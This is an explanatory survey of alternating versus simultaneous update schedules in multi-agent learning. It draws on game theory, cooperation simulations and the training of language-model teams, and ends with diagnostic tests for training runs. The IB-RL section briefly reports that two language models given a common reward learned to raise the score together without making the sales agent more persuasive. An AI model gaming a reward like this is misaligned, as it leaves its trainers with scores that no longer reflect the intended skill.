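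Negative momentum is not always best. Feng and colleagues also study payoffs with some curvature of their own, near an equilibrium where the interaction between the learners still dominates. There, lower values of β allow a wider range of step sizes, but a positive β converges fastest when steps are small. Alternation generally converges faster here too, under conditions that again require strong interaction.

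Simultaneous learners can also converge if they anticipate each other's movement. Suppose each learner assumes that its slope will change again by as much as it did last time. It then steps along twice the current slope minus the previous one. The table gives the approximate factor by which 1,000 rounds change the distance from equilibrium in the xy game, with η = 0.1:

| Rule | Simultaneous | Alternating |
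|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 145 | 1 |
| Momentum with β = −0.5 | 2.1 | 0.22 |
| Extrapolated slope | 0.006 | 0.00004 |

Alternating updates do better than simultaneous ones in every row. But simultaneous learners that extrapolate get much closer to equilibrium than alternating learners that use plain gradients or negative momentum. As in the comparison of MAPPO, HAPPO and CoPPO, accounting for the other learners' changes can matter more than the order of updates.

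### A game where only alternation reaches equilibrium

Programs for poker and similar games often use regret matching. A learner's regret for an action is the extra amount it would have earned by always playing that action. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, study a version that updates a mixed strategy, meaning a set of probabilities over actions, as follows:

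1. Against the opponent's current strategy, calculate how much more or less each action earns than the learner's own mixed strategy.
2. Add these differences to a running total for each action, and reset any negative total to zero.
3. Add half of the latest differences once more, as a forecast that the next round will resemble this one.
4. Play each action with a probability proportional to the result, ignoring negative values.

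In November 2026, they proved that the update order alone can decide whether this method reaches equilibrium. Their game is rock-paper-scissors with a poor fourth action. The cells give the row player's payoff, and the column player receives the negative:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| **3** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **4** | −4 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

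At the only equilibrium, both players choose each of the first three actions a third of the time. Both start by playing all four actions equally often, so the actions earn 1, 0.75, 0.75 and −2.5 on average. After one simultaneous update, both play the actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The duality gap, which is the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses, falls from 2 to 0.2. It rises to 0.32 after the second update, and its lower limit in the long run is at least 1/√3 (about 0.58). If the players instead take turns updating, with the same game, method and starting strategies, they converge to the equilibrium.

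Although the current strategies can fail to converge under simultaneous updates, their average still approaches equilibrium because each player's total regret grows no faster than the square root of T, the number of rounds. A trainer who can use the average policy may accept simultaneous updates, while one who deploys the final policy has more reason to alternate. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the alternating version converges to a single equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game in which each player makes one choice. The duality gap of its average strategies shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

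Poker programs used alternating updates long before this theory existed. Cepheus, which nearly solved two-player limit Texas hold'em in 2015, updated its players alternately, and so did Libratus, which reached superhuman strength in the no-limit game. Nguyen and colleagues compared six solvers on 15 benchmark games, and the half-forecast method did best overall. All six solvers alternated, so the comparison doesn't measure how much alternation helps.

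### Guarantees that need simultaneous play

Many convergence proofs start from low regret. If both players choose simultaneously, their payoffs cancel, and their regrets over T rounds add up to T times the duality gap of their average strategies. If both regrets are low, the averages are therefore close to an equilibrium. Under alternation, the row player's score uses the column player's new strategy, while the column player's score uses the column player's old strategy. The payoffs no longer cancel, so low regret may not imply that the averages are close to an equilibrium.

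A cycle in the xy game illustrates this. Let x and y range from −1 to 1, and let the first learner move first in every round:

| Round | x | Old y | New y | First learner's score | Second learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Both learners earn 2/3 on average. The best fixed x would have earned the first learner 1/3, and no fixed y would have earned the second learner anything, so neither has any regret. But their average strategies are x = 0 and y = 1/3, and the first learner could gain by playing x = 1 against y = 1/3. A proof that an algorithm has low regret is therefore not enough to recommend its alternating version. Nguyen and colleagues note that researchers have often tested alternating versions while proving results only for simultaneous ones. They provide the missing argument by scoring each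 strategy against both opposing strategies it meets.

Some methods have guarantees under either schedule. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (Sullins and Kash, October 2026) analyzes one of them. The method also predicts that the next payoffs will repeat the last ones, but it never lets the length of its regret vector shrink. Because the learner divides this vector by the sum of its entries to get probabilities, the same change in regrets moves the strategy less when the vector is long. If the players keep surprising each other, their regrets grow and their strategies change more slowly, which makes them easier to predict.

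Under both schedules, each player's total regret stays below a constant that depends on the game, and the duality gap of the current strategies goes to zero. The duality gap of the average strategies shrinks as 1/T. These results hold for two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions. Sullins and Kash extend them to games with hidden information and several moves, such as poker, but only if the game has an equilibrium in which each player gives positive probability to the actions that lead to every one of its decision points. The failure of simultaneous updates in the four-action game is therefore specific to one method, and a trainer can avoid it by changing the method instead of the schedule.

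### Order among many players

The order of turns hardly matters in potential games. But in large games with random payoffs and more than two players, taking turns in a fixed order almost never leads to a pure equilibrium (one where no player randomises), while taking turns in a random order nearly always does if one exists.

Heinrich and colleagues prove the negative result about fixed orders for any number of players above two. With 30 players and two actions each, their bound implies that a fixed order's chance of success is at most about 3.5 per cent. The positive result about random orders rests on an earlier theorem that covers only games with two actions per player. Heinrich and colleagues conjecture that it also holds for games with more actions, and their simulations agree. About 63 per cent of large random games have a pure equilibrium, and in the simulations a random order reached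 one about that often, even in fairly small games.

Players who update in a fixed order get stuck because, once a player faces the same situation again, everyone repeats the moves that followed last time. In a three-player example, players updating in a fixed order cycle through four joint choices forever, while a random order eventually lets a different player move, and the players leave the loop.

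The contrast disappears with two players. A player chosen twice in a row is already at its best response the second time and doesn't change its action, so a random order visits the same joint choices as strict alternation but takes about twice as long. With 100 actions each, both orders succeed in roughly 18 per cent of games. Heinrich and colleagues also simulated three-player games with long repeating schedules that were partly random. More randomness raised the success rate but slowed the successful runs.

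Independent random payoffs are a harsh test because real tasks usually have some structure. Learners that take small steps also may not follow the same cycles as exact best responses. A random update order is therefore most worth trying when the learners keep returning to the same policies.

### Update order in simulations of cooperation

Reaching an equilibrium more reliably isn't always good for the group, since in the prisoner's dilemma the equilibrium is mutual defection. Biologists and social scientists have long used simulations to study how cooperation survives, and in some of them its survival depends on simultaneous updating.

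In 1992, Nowak and May placed players on a square grid. Each player used one of two strategies, always cooperate or always defect, and in every generation copied the strategy of the highest-scoring player in its neighbourhood. Cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in shifting patterns, which suggested that living among neighbours is enough to sustain cooperation.

A year later, Huberman and Glance challenged this conclusion in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*. They repeated the simulation on a 99 by 99 grid, starting with one defector in the centre. When all players updated at once, they reproduced the patterns. When at most one player updated at a time, with the same average number of updates, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same thing happened from any starting grid with at least one defector. They argued that real societies have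 no global clock to synchronise decisions, so the patterns might be products of the computer model.

Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied in 1994 that cooperators can also survive when players update one at a time, if the temptation to defect is lower. The dispute is partly about how wide a range of payoffs supports cooperation. Huberman and Glance had themselves found that cooperation survived one-at-a-time updates when players compared scores from earlier moments, and that longer delays left more cooperators. Outdated information may therefore explain part of the effect of simultaneous updating, since players who all update at once also ignore one another's latest changes.

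*Parallel versus Sequential Update and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Righi and Takács, 2013) found a similar contrast on a network of 200 agents. At the start, a third always cooperated, a third always defected, and a third cooperated only across friendly links. Links could turn friendly or hostile, and agents could replace strained links. With parallel updates, unconditional cooperators came to dominate many runs. With sequential updates, they never exceeded their initial third, and they survived only if agents replaced links much more often than they changed strategy.

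However, the two versions also measure success differently. In the parallel version, agents compare average payoffs over all their neighbours. In the sequential version, two agents play once and the one with the lower payoff may copy the other. An unconditional cooperator never outscores its partner, because it scores 3 against 3 when the partner cooperates and 0 against 5 when the partner defects. The number of unconditional cooperators therefore cannot rise in the sequential version, regardless of update order. With averages, cooperation can spread, because a cooperator among cooperators earns 3, while a defector with one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones earns 2. The results of Righi and Takács are weak evidence about update order without a simulation that updates one agent at a time but uses average payoffs, which would separate the effect of update order from that of the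 payoff comparison.

Simultaneous updating does not favour cooperation in every game. In the snowdrift game, each player does best to cooperate if the other defects and to defect if the other cooperates. EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*, an online guide to evolutionary games, describes simulations in which players cooperate with some probability and interact only with neighbours. In the snowdrift game, this local structure promotes cooperation when players update asynchronously and inhibits it when they all update together. When players must instead always cooperate or always defect, the guide reports no qualitative difference between the two schedules. Under both, local structure helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the snowdrift game.

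## Training teams of language models

A team of language models splits a task into roles. One model may write a plan that another carries out, or propose an answer that another checks. Many recent teams use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) to learn from a score for the final result. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt. It calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that output's reward, and usually divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

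### Shared weights and separate adapters

Updating roles in turn does not keep a partner fixed if the roles share weights, as with policy-gradient agents that share a network. Many teams run every role on one model and distinguish them by prompt, so an update meant for the planner also changes the executor. In the two-number example, both numbers would move from 10 to 8 together, as in a simultaneous update. Real roles see different prompts, so an update for one usually carries over only partly to the other.

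Training a separate copy of the model for each role solves this but takes a lot of memory. Giving each role its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen base model, uses less memory. The most common type of adapter is LoRA. The trainer can freeze one role's adapter while training another's. The training framework *UnityMAS-O* (2026) supports one model for all roles, one for each group of related roles, or one per role.

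Separate adapters also tend to perform better. *Multi²* (2026) compared them with a single shared adapter, leaving the rest of the training unchanged, and the separate adapters scored 6 to 25 points higher on all five measures. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a searcher and an answer generator learned slightly faster at first with a shared adapter, but ended up performing better with separate ones.

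A shared adapter may learn more slowly than separate ones because of how the training loss is averaged, rather than because the roles conflict. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of team at three model sizes on mathematics and programming, with all roles learning from the same episodes. Separate adapters learned faster than a shared one and usually reached a higher peak. With the shared adapter, the loss averaged each output over its own tokens, which gave roles that write short verdicts more than their share of the gradient and slowed learning in the roles that write solutions. Once the researchers reweighted the gradient, the shared adapter learned as fast and peaked as high as the separate ones.

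When each role had its own adapter, some teams ran three instances of a role in parallel, so that role's adapter took three optimiser steps for each step a single-instance role took. These adapters could drift after accuracy peaked, and accuracy then fell. Merging the three steps into one delayed the decline. Roles that nominally update together can therefore change at quite different speeds. Zeng and colleagues ran each combination only once and treat differences under about two points as ties.

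### EviDARL's alternating schedule

In November 2026, *EviDARL* applied alternating updates to questions whose answers are spread over several tables. The team has two agents, each with its own adapter on a frozen model of eight billion parameters. Each adapter has about 1 per cent as many weights as the base model. The agents answer a question as follows:

1. The evidence agent sees the question, the column names and one sample row per table, and writes a program to extract the relevant data.
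2. The program runs on the full tables, and its output becomes the evidence.
3. The answering agent answers from the evidence. If the program failed or the evidence looks insufficient, it reads the full tables instead.

Both agents first learn to imitate successful examples from GPT-5.5. Reinforcement learning then runs for three cycles. In each cycle, the answering agent trains for an epoch (one pass through the training questions, or about 66 updates) while the evidence agent is frozen, and then they swap. The answering agent's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The evidence agent's reward is at most 1, with 0.7 depending on whether the frozen answering agent gets the question right and the rest on keeping the necessary columns and formatting the output correctly. The two rewards are closely linked but not identical, so the guarantee for learners that share a fitness does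 not strictly apply.

On the MMQA benchmark, the team's answers exactly matched the reference on 219 of 323 questions (67.80 per cent), up from 57.28 per cent after imitation alone. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which are far larger models, matched it on 217 and 215 questions respectively.

The paper justifies alternation by stating that updating both agents simultaneously makes training unstable. Its experiments do not test this. They compare several ways of taking turns, and none updates both agents at once:

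| Schedule | Two-table questions | Three-table questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 58.82% | 53.92% |
| One pass, evidence agent first | 44.80% | 31.68% |
| Switch every epoch | 70.59% | 61.76% |
| Switch every half-epoch | 69.23% | 61.76% |
| Switch every step, after one full cycle | 65.16% | 59.80% |

The one-pass run scored lower than imitation alone, so it supports repeated alternation less strongly than it appears to. If that run started from the same imitation-trained agents, reinforcement learning made the team worse, and too little interaction would not explain that. The run also trained the agents in the opposite order. Elsewhere the paper argues for training the answering agent first, because the evidence agent's reward is only as reliable as the agent that uses the evidence. The order may therefore have caused much of the decline.

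Switching every step is the closest of these schedules to simultaneous updating, since the partner changes by only one step between a learner's updates. The run that used this schedule still gained about six points over imitation and showed no sign of collapse. It answered 14 fewer questions correctly than the run that switched every epoch, but this gap could be partly due to chance, as the paper does not measure how much results vary between training runs.

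A single policy that performs both stages, trained with comparable rewards, answered 196 questions correctly, 23 fewer than the two-agent system. But the two-agent system has separate weights as well as alternating updates, and either could account for the difference.

### Arguments that each turn improves the team

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Capability Gap*, introduced a method called joint alignment tuning, or MOAT. A planner breaks a task into subgoals, and a grounding agent turns them into calls to tools such as a calculator. The two agents take turns:

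1. With the grounding agent fixed, the planner proposes 15 plans for each task. The trainer measures how probable the correct tool calls are for the grounding agent after each plan. The measure is perplexity, which is lower when the calls are more probable. The planner then learns to prefer the plan with the lowest perplexity to the one with the highest.
2. With the planner fixed, the grounding agent learns from its own tool calls for those plans, after a larger model has corrected the wrong ones.

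Zhu and colleagues argue that the expected reward never falls and so converges, as it does for learners that take turns and share a fitness. But their argument also assumes that lower perplexity means higher reward and that preference training always improves the planner. They support the first assumption by noting that perplexity and reward are negatively correlated, but this does not establish it, because a negative correlation allows exceptions. For example, if three plans have perplexities of 1.2, 1.5 and 3.0 and succeed 60, 80 and 10 per cent of the time, the correlation is −0.91, yet switching from the second plan to the first lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points.

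Across three base models, MOAT beat independently trained agents by 2.5 to 3.1 points on tasks used in training and by 1.3 to 4.4 points on new ones. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, independently trained agents still scored lower than MOAT when trained for the same number of epochs. This comparison does not equalize compute, however, because MOAT also samples plans and uses a 32-billion-parameter model to correct tool calls.

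The ablation suggests that mutual adaptation added little on the two web tasks tested. The full method averaged 46.80, against 44.1 for independent training. Without the grounding agent's training turns, the average was 46.24, so a planner that adapted to a fixed partner achieved about four fifths of the gain.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) analyses alternating updates more formally. The team has a Thinker, which writes out reasoning, and a Solver, which gives the answer. The Thinker's reward is a difference reward, based on the team's result minus the result when the Solver answers alone. Without the Solver there would be no answer to score, so the Solver's reward combines the team's result with its solo result.

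Their theorem, from March 2026, concerns one agent's update while the other is fixed:

gain in team score ≥ Δ − 2√2 · γε√δ / (1 − γ)²

Δ is the gain predicted from the old policy's data, ε is the size of the largest advantage, γ is the discount factor, and δ is the limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies. With γ = 0.99, the subtracted term is 198 times the largest Δ that such a step allows, so this bound, like the one for IPPO and MAPPO, cannot guarantee any improvement. If each agent's whole response counts as one action, γ can be 0 and the subtracted term disappears. The theorem then amounts to little more than the statement that a learner improves the team if it does better with a fixed partner.

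Li and colleagues call the theorem a sanity check and say it does not guarantee convergence for practical GRPO. Their experiments compare rewards but do not compare update schedules. With GRPO, teams trained with counterfactual credit solved 5 to 11 more of the 500 problems in a mathematics test than teams trained with a shared reward. These results come from single runs, which also required extra evaluations.

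In *SAT*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) update agents one at a time, collecting fresh episodes from the partly updated team before each update. They argue that joint updates compound the shifts in the data each agent sees. Their improvement bound is weak because, at γ = 0.99, its penalty is 99 times the largest predicted gain. A team of three four-billion-parameter agents trained this way beat a single 32-billion-parameter model by an average of 3.9 per cent on two sets of competition problems. This is a good result for small models, but a comparison with one large model doesn't show how much sequential updating contributed.

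*DUET* (2026) alternates between revising a solver and revising its grader, because if both changed in the same round, it would be hard to tell which revision had helped. Alternating makes the system easier to debug, even if simultaneous updates would be just as stable.

### Roles that learn together

Other systems train several roles on the same episodes. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) gives every agent a private adapter and the same team advantage, and trains each adapter only on its own agent's decisions. When agents share a score and the steps are small enough, such updates approximate gradient ascent on the team's performance, as they do for simpler learners.

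*Stronger-MAS* (2025) reports a large benefit from training agents together. On a planning task, a tool-using agent and a coding agent that had trained separately reached 16 per cent accuracy as a team. Agents that had trained together reached 96 per cent, but this fell to 6 per cent when they exchanged roles, so they had come to depend on each other. Alternating updates would also have let them adapt to each other, so the result supports joint training over separate training but doesn't show that simultaneous updates are better than alternating ones.

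Only some teams need their models to adapt to each other. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, pairing a generator with an evaluator gave the clearest benefit. With 1.7-billion-parameter models and separate adapters, training raised the pair's accuracy in mathematics from 28.7 to 57.6 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent for a single model trained alone. The evaluator learned to send back unfinished answers, and the generator learned to complete them. In the other two kinds of team, training one model alone and using it in every role worked as well or better, so the choice of update schedule matters little for teams like these.

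Some developers avoid non-stationarity by training only one role. Zeng and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, whose developers froze its sub-agents to avoid instability and uncertainty about which agent deserved credit. The agent in training has stationary partners, but they never learn to work with it.

*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu et al., 2026) surveys many more designs. One, WaltzRL, trains a conversation agent jointly with a critic that is rewarded only when its advice improves the next reply. In another, CORY, one agent answers, a second revises the answer, and the two periodically swap roles.

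Unstable joint training may have causes other than simultaneous updating. *Dr. MAS* (2026) traces sudden jumps in the gradient to the use of one GRPO baseline for agents with different typical rewards. Suppose one agent's two outputs earn 0.8 and 1.0 and the other's earn 0 and 0.2. With a common baseline, the first agent's advantages are about 0.7 and 1.2, so training reinforces even its worse output. Both of the second agent's advantages are negative. With separate baselines, each agent's better output gets an advantage of +1 and its worse output gets −1. Separate baselines made training more stable with both shared and separate models, and they don't require a different update schedule.

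### Partner pools and update switches

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, train two language models whose interests differ. In one task, a sales agent telephones a customer and tries to arrange further contact, while the customer model earns its reward for behaving realistically. In the other, two agents bargain over books, hats and balls. The roles learn from the same dialogues, but each has its own weights, reward, baseline and optimiser. The method, isolated bilateral reinforcement learning, dates from August 2026 and adds two measures against instability:

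- **Partner pools.** The trainer saves earlier versions of each role. In 70 per cent of iterations, both roles face the current version of the other. In 20 per cent, the sales agent practises with an earlier customer, and in 10 per cent the customer practises with an earlier sales agent.
- **Update switches.** At each iteration, a switch for each role determines whether it updates. The customer updates half as often as the sales agent, at a tenth of the learning rate.

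If the updates are otherwise similar in size, the customer changes about a twentieth as fast as the sales agent. The schedule therefore resembles learning on two timescales more than taking turns.

Without the pools and the staggered updates, the sales agent's reward began to collapse after about 25 iterations. Its replies became repetitive templates, and the researchers stopped the run at iteration 39 of 90. This is direct evidence that plain simultaneous training can fail, but Wang and colleagues removed both measures together and acknowledge that the result supports only the combination. The two roles also had separate rewards, which makes simultaneous updates riskier than in a team with a shared score.

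Training both roles on a common reward lowered the proportion of test customers persuaded in at least one of three calls from 89.6 per cent, under the full method, to 38.0 per cent. The two models had learned to raise the score together without making the sales agent more persuasive. A shared reward helps only if it measures what the trainer wants, and this sales agent had to persuade customers who had not learned to cooperate with it.

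Wang and colleagues also tested agents that had trained against a partner frozen for the whole run. These are the rates at which the larger bargaining agents reached a deal:

| Training | With training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a fixed Qwen-3.5-9B | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Against a fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
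| Both roles learning, first agent | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |
| Both roles learning, second agent | 97.4% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 70.6% |

The agent trained against Qwen scored 30 points lower when paired with DeepSeek, much as the card-playing agents trained against frozen partners did badly with unfamiliar ones. But the agent trained against DeepSeek did slightly better with GLM-5.2 than with its own training partner, so a fixed partner does not always cause overfitting. Training against a variety of models was not enough on its own to ensure good results. In the sales task, an agent trained against three fixed models succeeded with 64.2 per cent of customers, compared with 84.6 per cent for the best agent trained against a single fixed model.

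### No clean comparison of the two schedules

None of these results comes from a test that trains the same roles, with separate weights and the same rewards, both in turn and simultaneously at equal compute. The most relevant experiments compare other things:

| System | Schedule | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| EviDARL | In turn | A single pass, and turns of other lengths |
| MOAT | In turn | Independent training |
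| Stronger-MAS | Together | Agents trained separately, then combined |
| IB-RL | Together, at different rates | Fixed partners, and training without pools or staggering |

The evidence that agents benefit from adapting to their partners is therefore much better than the evidence about the order in which they should adapt. CoPES, which updates blocks of a single model's parameters simultaneously, does not establish which order is better for multiple agents either.

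Equal compute is also harder to define for language models than for small policies, because generating text takes much of the training time. EviDARL used 396 updates, 198 for each agent. A simultaneous version with 198 rounds would give each agent the same number of updates but use about half as many rounds of generated text, while a version with 396 rounds would give each agent twice as many updates.

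Alternation can also change which answers GRPO compares. Suppose the evidence agent writes eight programs for one question and the answering agent responds once to each result. The eight answers are based on different evidence, so a sound answer may get a low advantage because its evidence was poor. Sampling eight answers for every piece of evidence would take 64 answers. With the evidence agent frozen, the trainer can instead sample eight answers from one piece of evidence. A simultaneous version that compares answers based on different evidence may learn more slowly because its advantages are noisier, even if the evidence agent's updates do no harm.

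## Telling whether the update schedule is at fault

The update schedule can make a training run stall, oscillate or get worse, but noisy gradients, an inferior optimum and conflicting rewards can all produce the same training curve. Three tests help to separate these causes. They require saved copies of every learner's policy (checkpoints) and a way to evaluate any combination of these policies.

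### Scoring every checkpoint with every partner

A training curve shows only how learners score with their current partners. A cross-table also shows how they score with partners from other checkpoints. The three tables below use invented numbers. A1 to A3 are successive checkpoints of learner A, B1 to B3 are successive checkpoints of learner B, and each cell gives a pair's shared score out of 100. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the pairs that trained together.

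Steady progress looks like this:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 40 | 46 | 50 |
| **A2** | 47 | 60 | 66 |
| **A3** | 52 | 67 | 78 |

Scores rise along every row and down every column, so each new checkpoint does better with old partners as well as current ones. If scores decreased down a column, A would have lost an earlier ability.

Cycling looks different:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
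| **A1** | 20 | 80 | 22 |
| **A2** | 78 | 21 | 81 |
| **A3** | 19 | 79 | 20 |

The first and third rows nearly match, and so do the first and third columns, so both learners have returned to earlier policies. If the checkpoints come from consecutive simultaneous updates, the table also shows that the team stays near 20 only because both learners changed at once. Updating only A would have produced A2 with B1, which scores 78, and updating only B would have produced A1 with B2, which scores 80. The interference between the two changes is 21 − 78 − 80 + 20 = −117. In the first table, the same sum gives 60 − 47 − 46 + 40 = 7, so the changes helped each other. Large negative interference at update after update is direct evidence that the learners should take turns or shorten their steps.

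In the third pattern, each learner overfits to its latest partner:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 60 | 35 | 20 |
| **A2** | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| **A3** | 22 | 40 | 75 |

The diagonal climbs from 60 to 75, so training appears to be going well, but every checkpoint does badly with partners from any other time. If the policies must work with unfamiliar partners, the trainer should also test learners from separate runs together. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested five independently trained sets of simulated drivers this way and found that they did about as well with one another as with partners from their own run.

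The full table grows quickly with the number of learners. Four learners with ten checkpoints each have 10,000 combinations. Only 370 of these have at least three learners at the same checkpoint, and those still show most of these patterns.

### Ancestral opponents

Researchers in competitive coevolution developed tables comparing generations because they could learn almost nothing from their fitness curves. If predators and prey improve equally fast, the predators' success rate stays flat. In 1995 Cliff and Miller, who were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponent of every earlier generation and shading a grid by the results. Steady progress should appear as a smooth gradient and cycling as diagonal bands.

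Published grids seldom look like either ideal. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found 22 published grids. Eight showed progress, four showed none, ten had an irregular "tartan" pattern, and none had regular bands. They could produce bands by coevolving two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players, which completed a cycle about every 40 generations. But they also showed that both irregular cycles and random drift produce tartan, so a tartan grid is not enough to diagnose cycling.

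Recording behaviour as well as scores can reveal a cycle. In one rock-paper-scissors experiment, researchers marked every generation in which the best player in one population chose paper more than 66 per cent of the time, or the best player in the other chose rock that often. The marks formed a repeating sequence, which confirmed the cycle. Popovici and De Jong's *The dynamics of the best individuals in co-evolution* similarly analyses the path traced by each generation's best individuals. If a single number describes each learner, a trainer can plot that path directly. For neural networks, the trainer needs a behavioural measure, such as how often a robot passes an obstacle on the left.

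In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon used only every tenth generation instead of filling in the full table, which reduced the pairings for a 500-generation run from 250,000 to 2,500. They argue that this loses only short-term detail, which is unimportant for judging long-term progress. But that detail is essential for judging an update schedule, because two learners that swap policies at every update appear unchanged when sampled at every tenth one. A trainer should therefore save some consecutive checkpoints as well as widely spaced ones.

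Beating one's ancestors also does not prove general skill. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which individuals evolved against all previous champions improved more steadily against their own ancestors. In some conditions, they still lost to individuals evolved against only the latest champion.

In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) applied a cross-table to three training schedules. They trained a controller for two turbines alongside an adversary that falsified its sensor readings. The controller and adversary either took turns learning against the latest opponent, took turns learning against a pool of all earlier opponents, or learned simultaneously. Under the first schedule, the table showed forgetting that would not have been visible on the diagonal alone: one later controller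 could no longer cope with ordinary sensor noise, and another did badly with accurate sensors. Yet this schedule also produced the most robust controller, which generated about 8 per cent more power than standard control even in its worst case, while other trained controllers lost up to 39 per cent. The most robust controller was number 7, not the last one, so the table is also useful for choosing which checkpoint to keep.

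This is weak evidence for sequential updates in general, because the simultaneous version also used one simulator instead of six and collected more steps between updates. It trained both agents on the same steps, so an equal number of iterations probably gave it about half as much experience as the sequential version.

When a table reveals cycling between opponents, a common remedy is to train against a mixture of old ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that a uniform mixture wastes many games on weak opponents, and describes a variant that chooses opponents based on how likely the learner is to beat them.

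### Freezing all learners but one

The second test measures how much each learner could gain if its partners stood still:

1. Load the latest checkpoint of every learner.
2. Freeze all but one, and train that one for a fixed number of updates on fresh data.
3. Compare its individual fitness and the joint fitness before and after, over enough episodes to average out the noise.
4. Restore the checkpoint and repeat for each of the other learners.
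5. As a control, restore it once more and continue the original schedule for the same number of updates per learner.

If learners improve when their partners are frozen but not in the control, where all of them keep updating, they were lagging behind partners that kept changing. In the three-learner example, after one round of full simultaneous best responses, training learner 1 alone raises F from −9.98 to −1.33, while continuing to update all three lowers it to −25.56. If learners improve just as much in the control, the run only needed more training.

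A gain may also come from exploiting the frozen partner. In *MARSHAL* (2025), language models trained on strategy games against fixed expert opponents did markedly worse on unfamiliar games than those trained by self-play. Testing the newly trained learner with several partner checkpoints shows whether its gain holds with other versions of the partner.

When learners have separate fitnesses, gains in this test are not enough to show that the schedule is at fault. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can gain against any frozen opponent that favours one move, whichever schedule produced that opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, the sum of the two players' gains estimates the duality gap. Repeating the test at several checkpoints shows whether that gap is shrinking.

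If no learner gains, the team is probably at an agent-by-agent optimum, and changing the schedule alone will not move the team away from it. *ACPO* (2026) gives an example in which two agents choose among A, B and C. They earn 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, 20 if both choose C, and −20 if their choices differ. When both choose A, either agent would lose 25 by switching alone, so best responses keep them at A under any schedule.

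*ACPO* solves this problem by making the second agent's policy depend on the first agent's choice. In the first round of learning, the second agent learns to match whatever the first one picks, so in the second round the first agent can switch to C and both earn 20. All the agents update simultaneously, and the paper proves that an idealised version with exact values always reaches the joint optimum. The drawback is that later agents must know or predict what earlier ones will do.

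A learner may also fail to improve because it has stopped exploring. Before concluding that it has reached an optimum, the trainer should train a new policy from scratch against the same frozen partners. If the new policy does better, the problem is how the original learner searches.

### Shortening the step and enlarging the batch

In the third test, the trainer keeps the update order but halves the step size and runs twice as many updates, so that the learners can still move as far. If the oscillation stops, overshoot is the likely cause. In the three-learner example, moving 80 per cent of the way to the best response multiplies the numbers by −1.08 each round, so the oscillation grows. At 40 per cent, the multiplier is −0.04 and the oscillation nearly disappears.

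An oscillation that weakens but persists suggests that the learners have conflicting interests. In the zero-sum xy game, for example, shorter steps only slow the learners' drift away from equilibrium.

Reducing the step size can stop an oscillation caused by either overshoot or noise, because smaller steps also average out noise. Enlarging the batch at the original step size can distinguish the two causes, because it reduces noise but not overshoot. The learners were reacting to noise if the larger batch alone stops the oscillation, and overshooting if only the smaller step does.

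### Three budgets for comparing schedules

If the tests suggest that the schedule is at fault, the next step is to try another one on the same task. For a fair comparison, both schedules must have the same number of environment samples, amount of gradient computation or wall-clock time.

Take four learners, and suppose that collecting a batch of experience takes 10 minutes and updating one learner takes 2. Simultaneous updates run on four machines at once. One round, in which every learner updates once, then costs:

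| Schedule | Batches | Learner updates | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| In turn, shared batch | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| In turn, fresh batches | 4 | 4 | 48 |

Now suppose that the schedules need 100, 80 and 50 rounds to reach the same score. These numbers are invented too, but it is plausible that fresher information makes each round more effective. The totals are:

| Schedule | Batches | Learner updates | Hours |
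|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 100 | 400 | **20** |
| In turn, shared batch | **80** | 320 | 24 |
| In turn, fresh batches | 200 | **200** | 40 |

Each schedule is best on one budget, but which is fastest also depends on the hardware. If a single machine has to run all four updates one after another, the simultaneous schedule takes 30 hours and the shared batch becomes the fastest option.

Wang and colleagues timed training on a simulated ant controlled by four agents. HAPPO, which updates agents in turn, spent 84 minutes on updates, while MAPPO, which updates them together, spent 26. Collecting samples took about six hours with either method, so HAPPO's total time was only 12 per cent longer. *FP3O* (2023) likewise attributes about 85 per cent of MAPPO's running time to collecting samples. Zhong and colleagues measured an overhead of 8 to 9 per cent for HAPPO over 10 million steps on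 two simulated-robot tasks.

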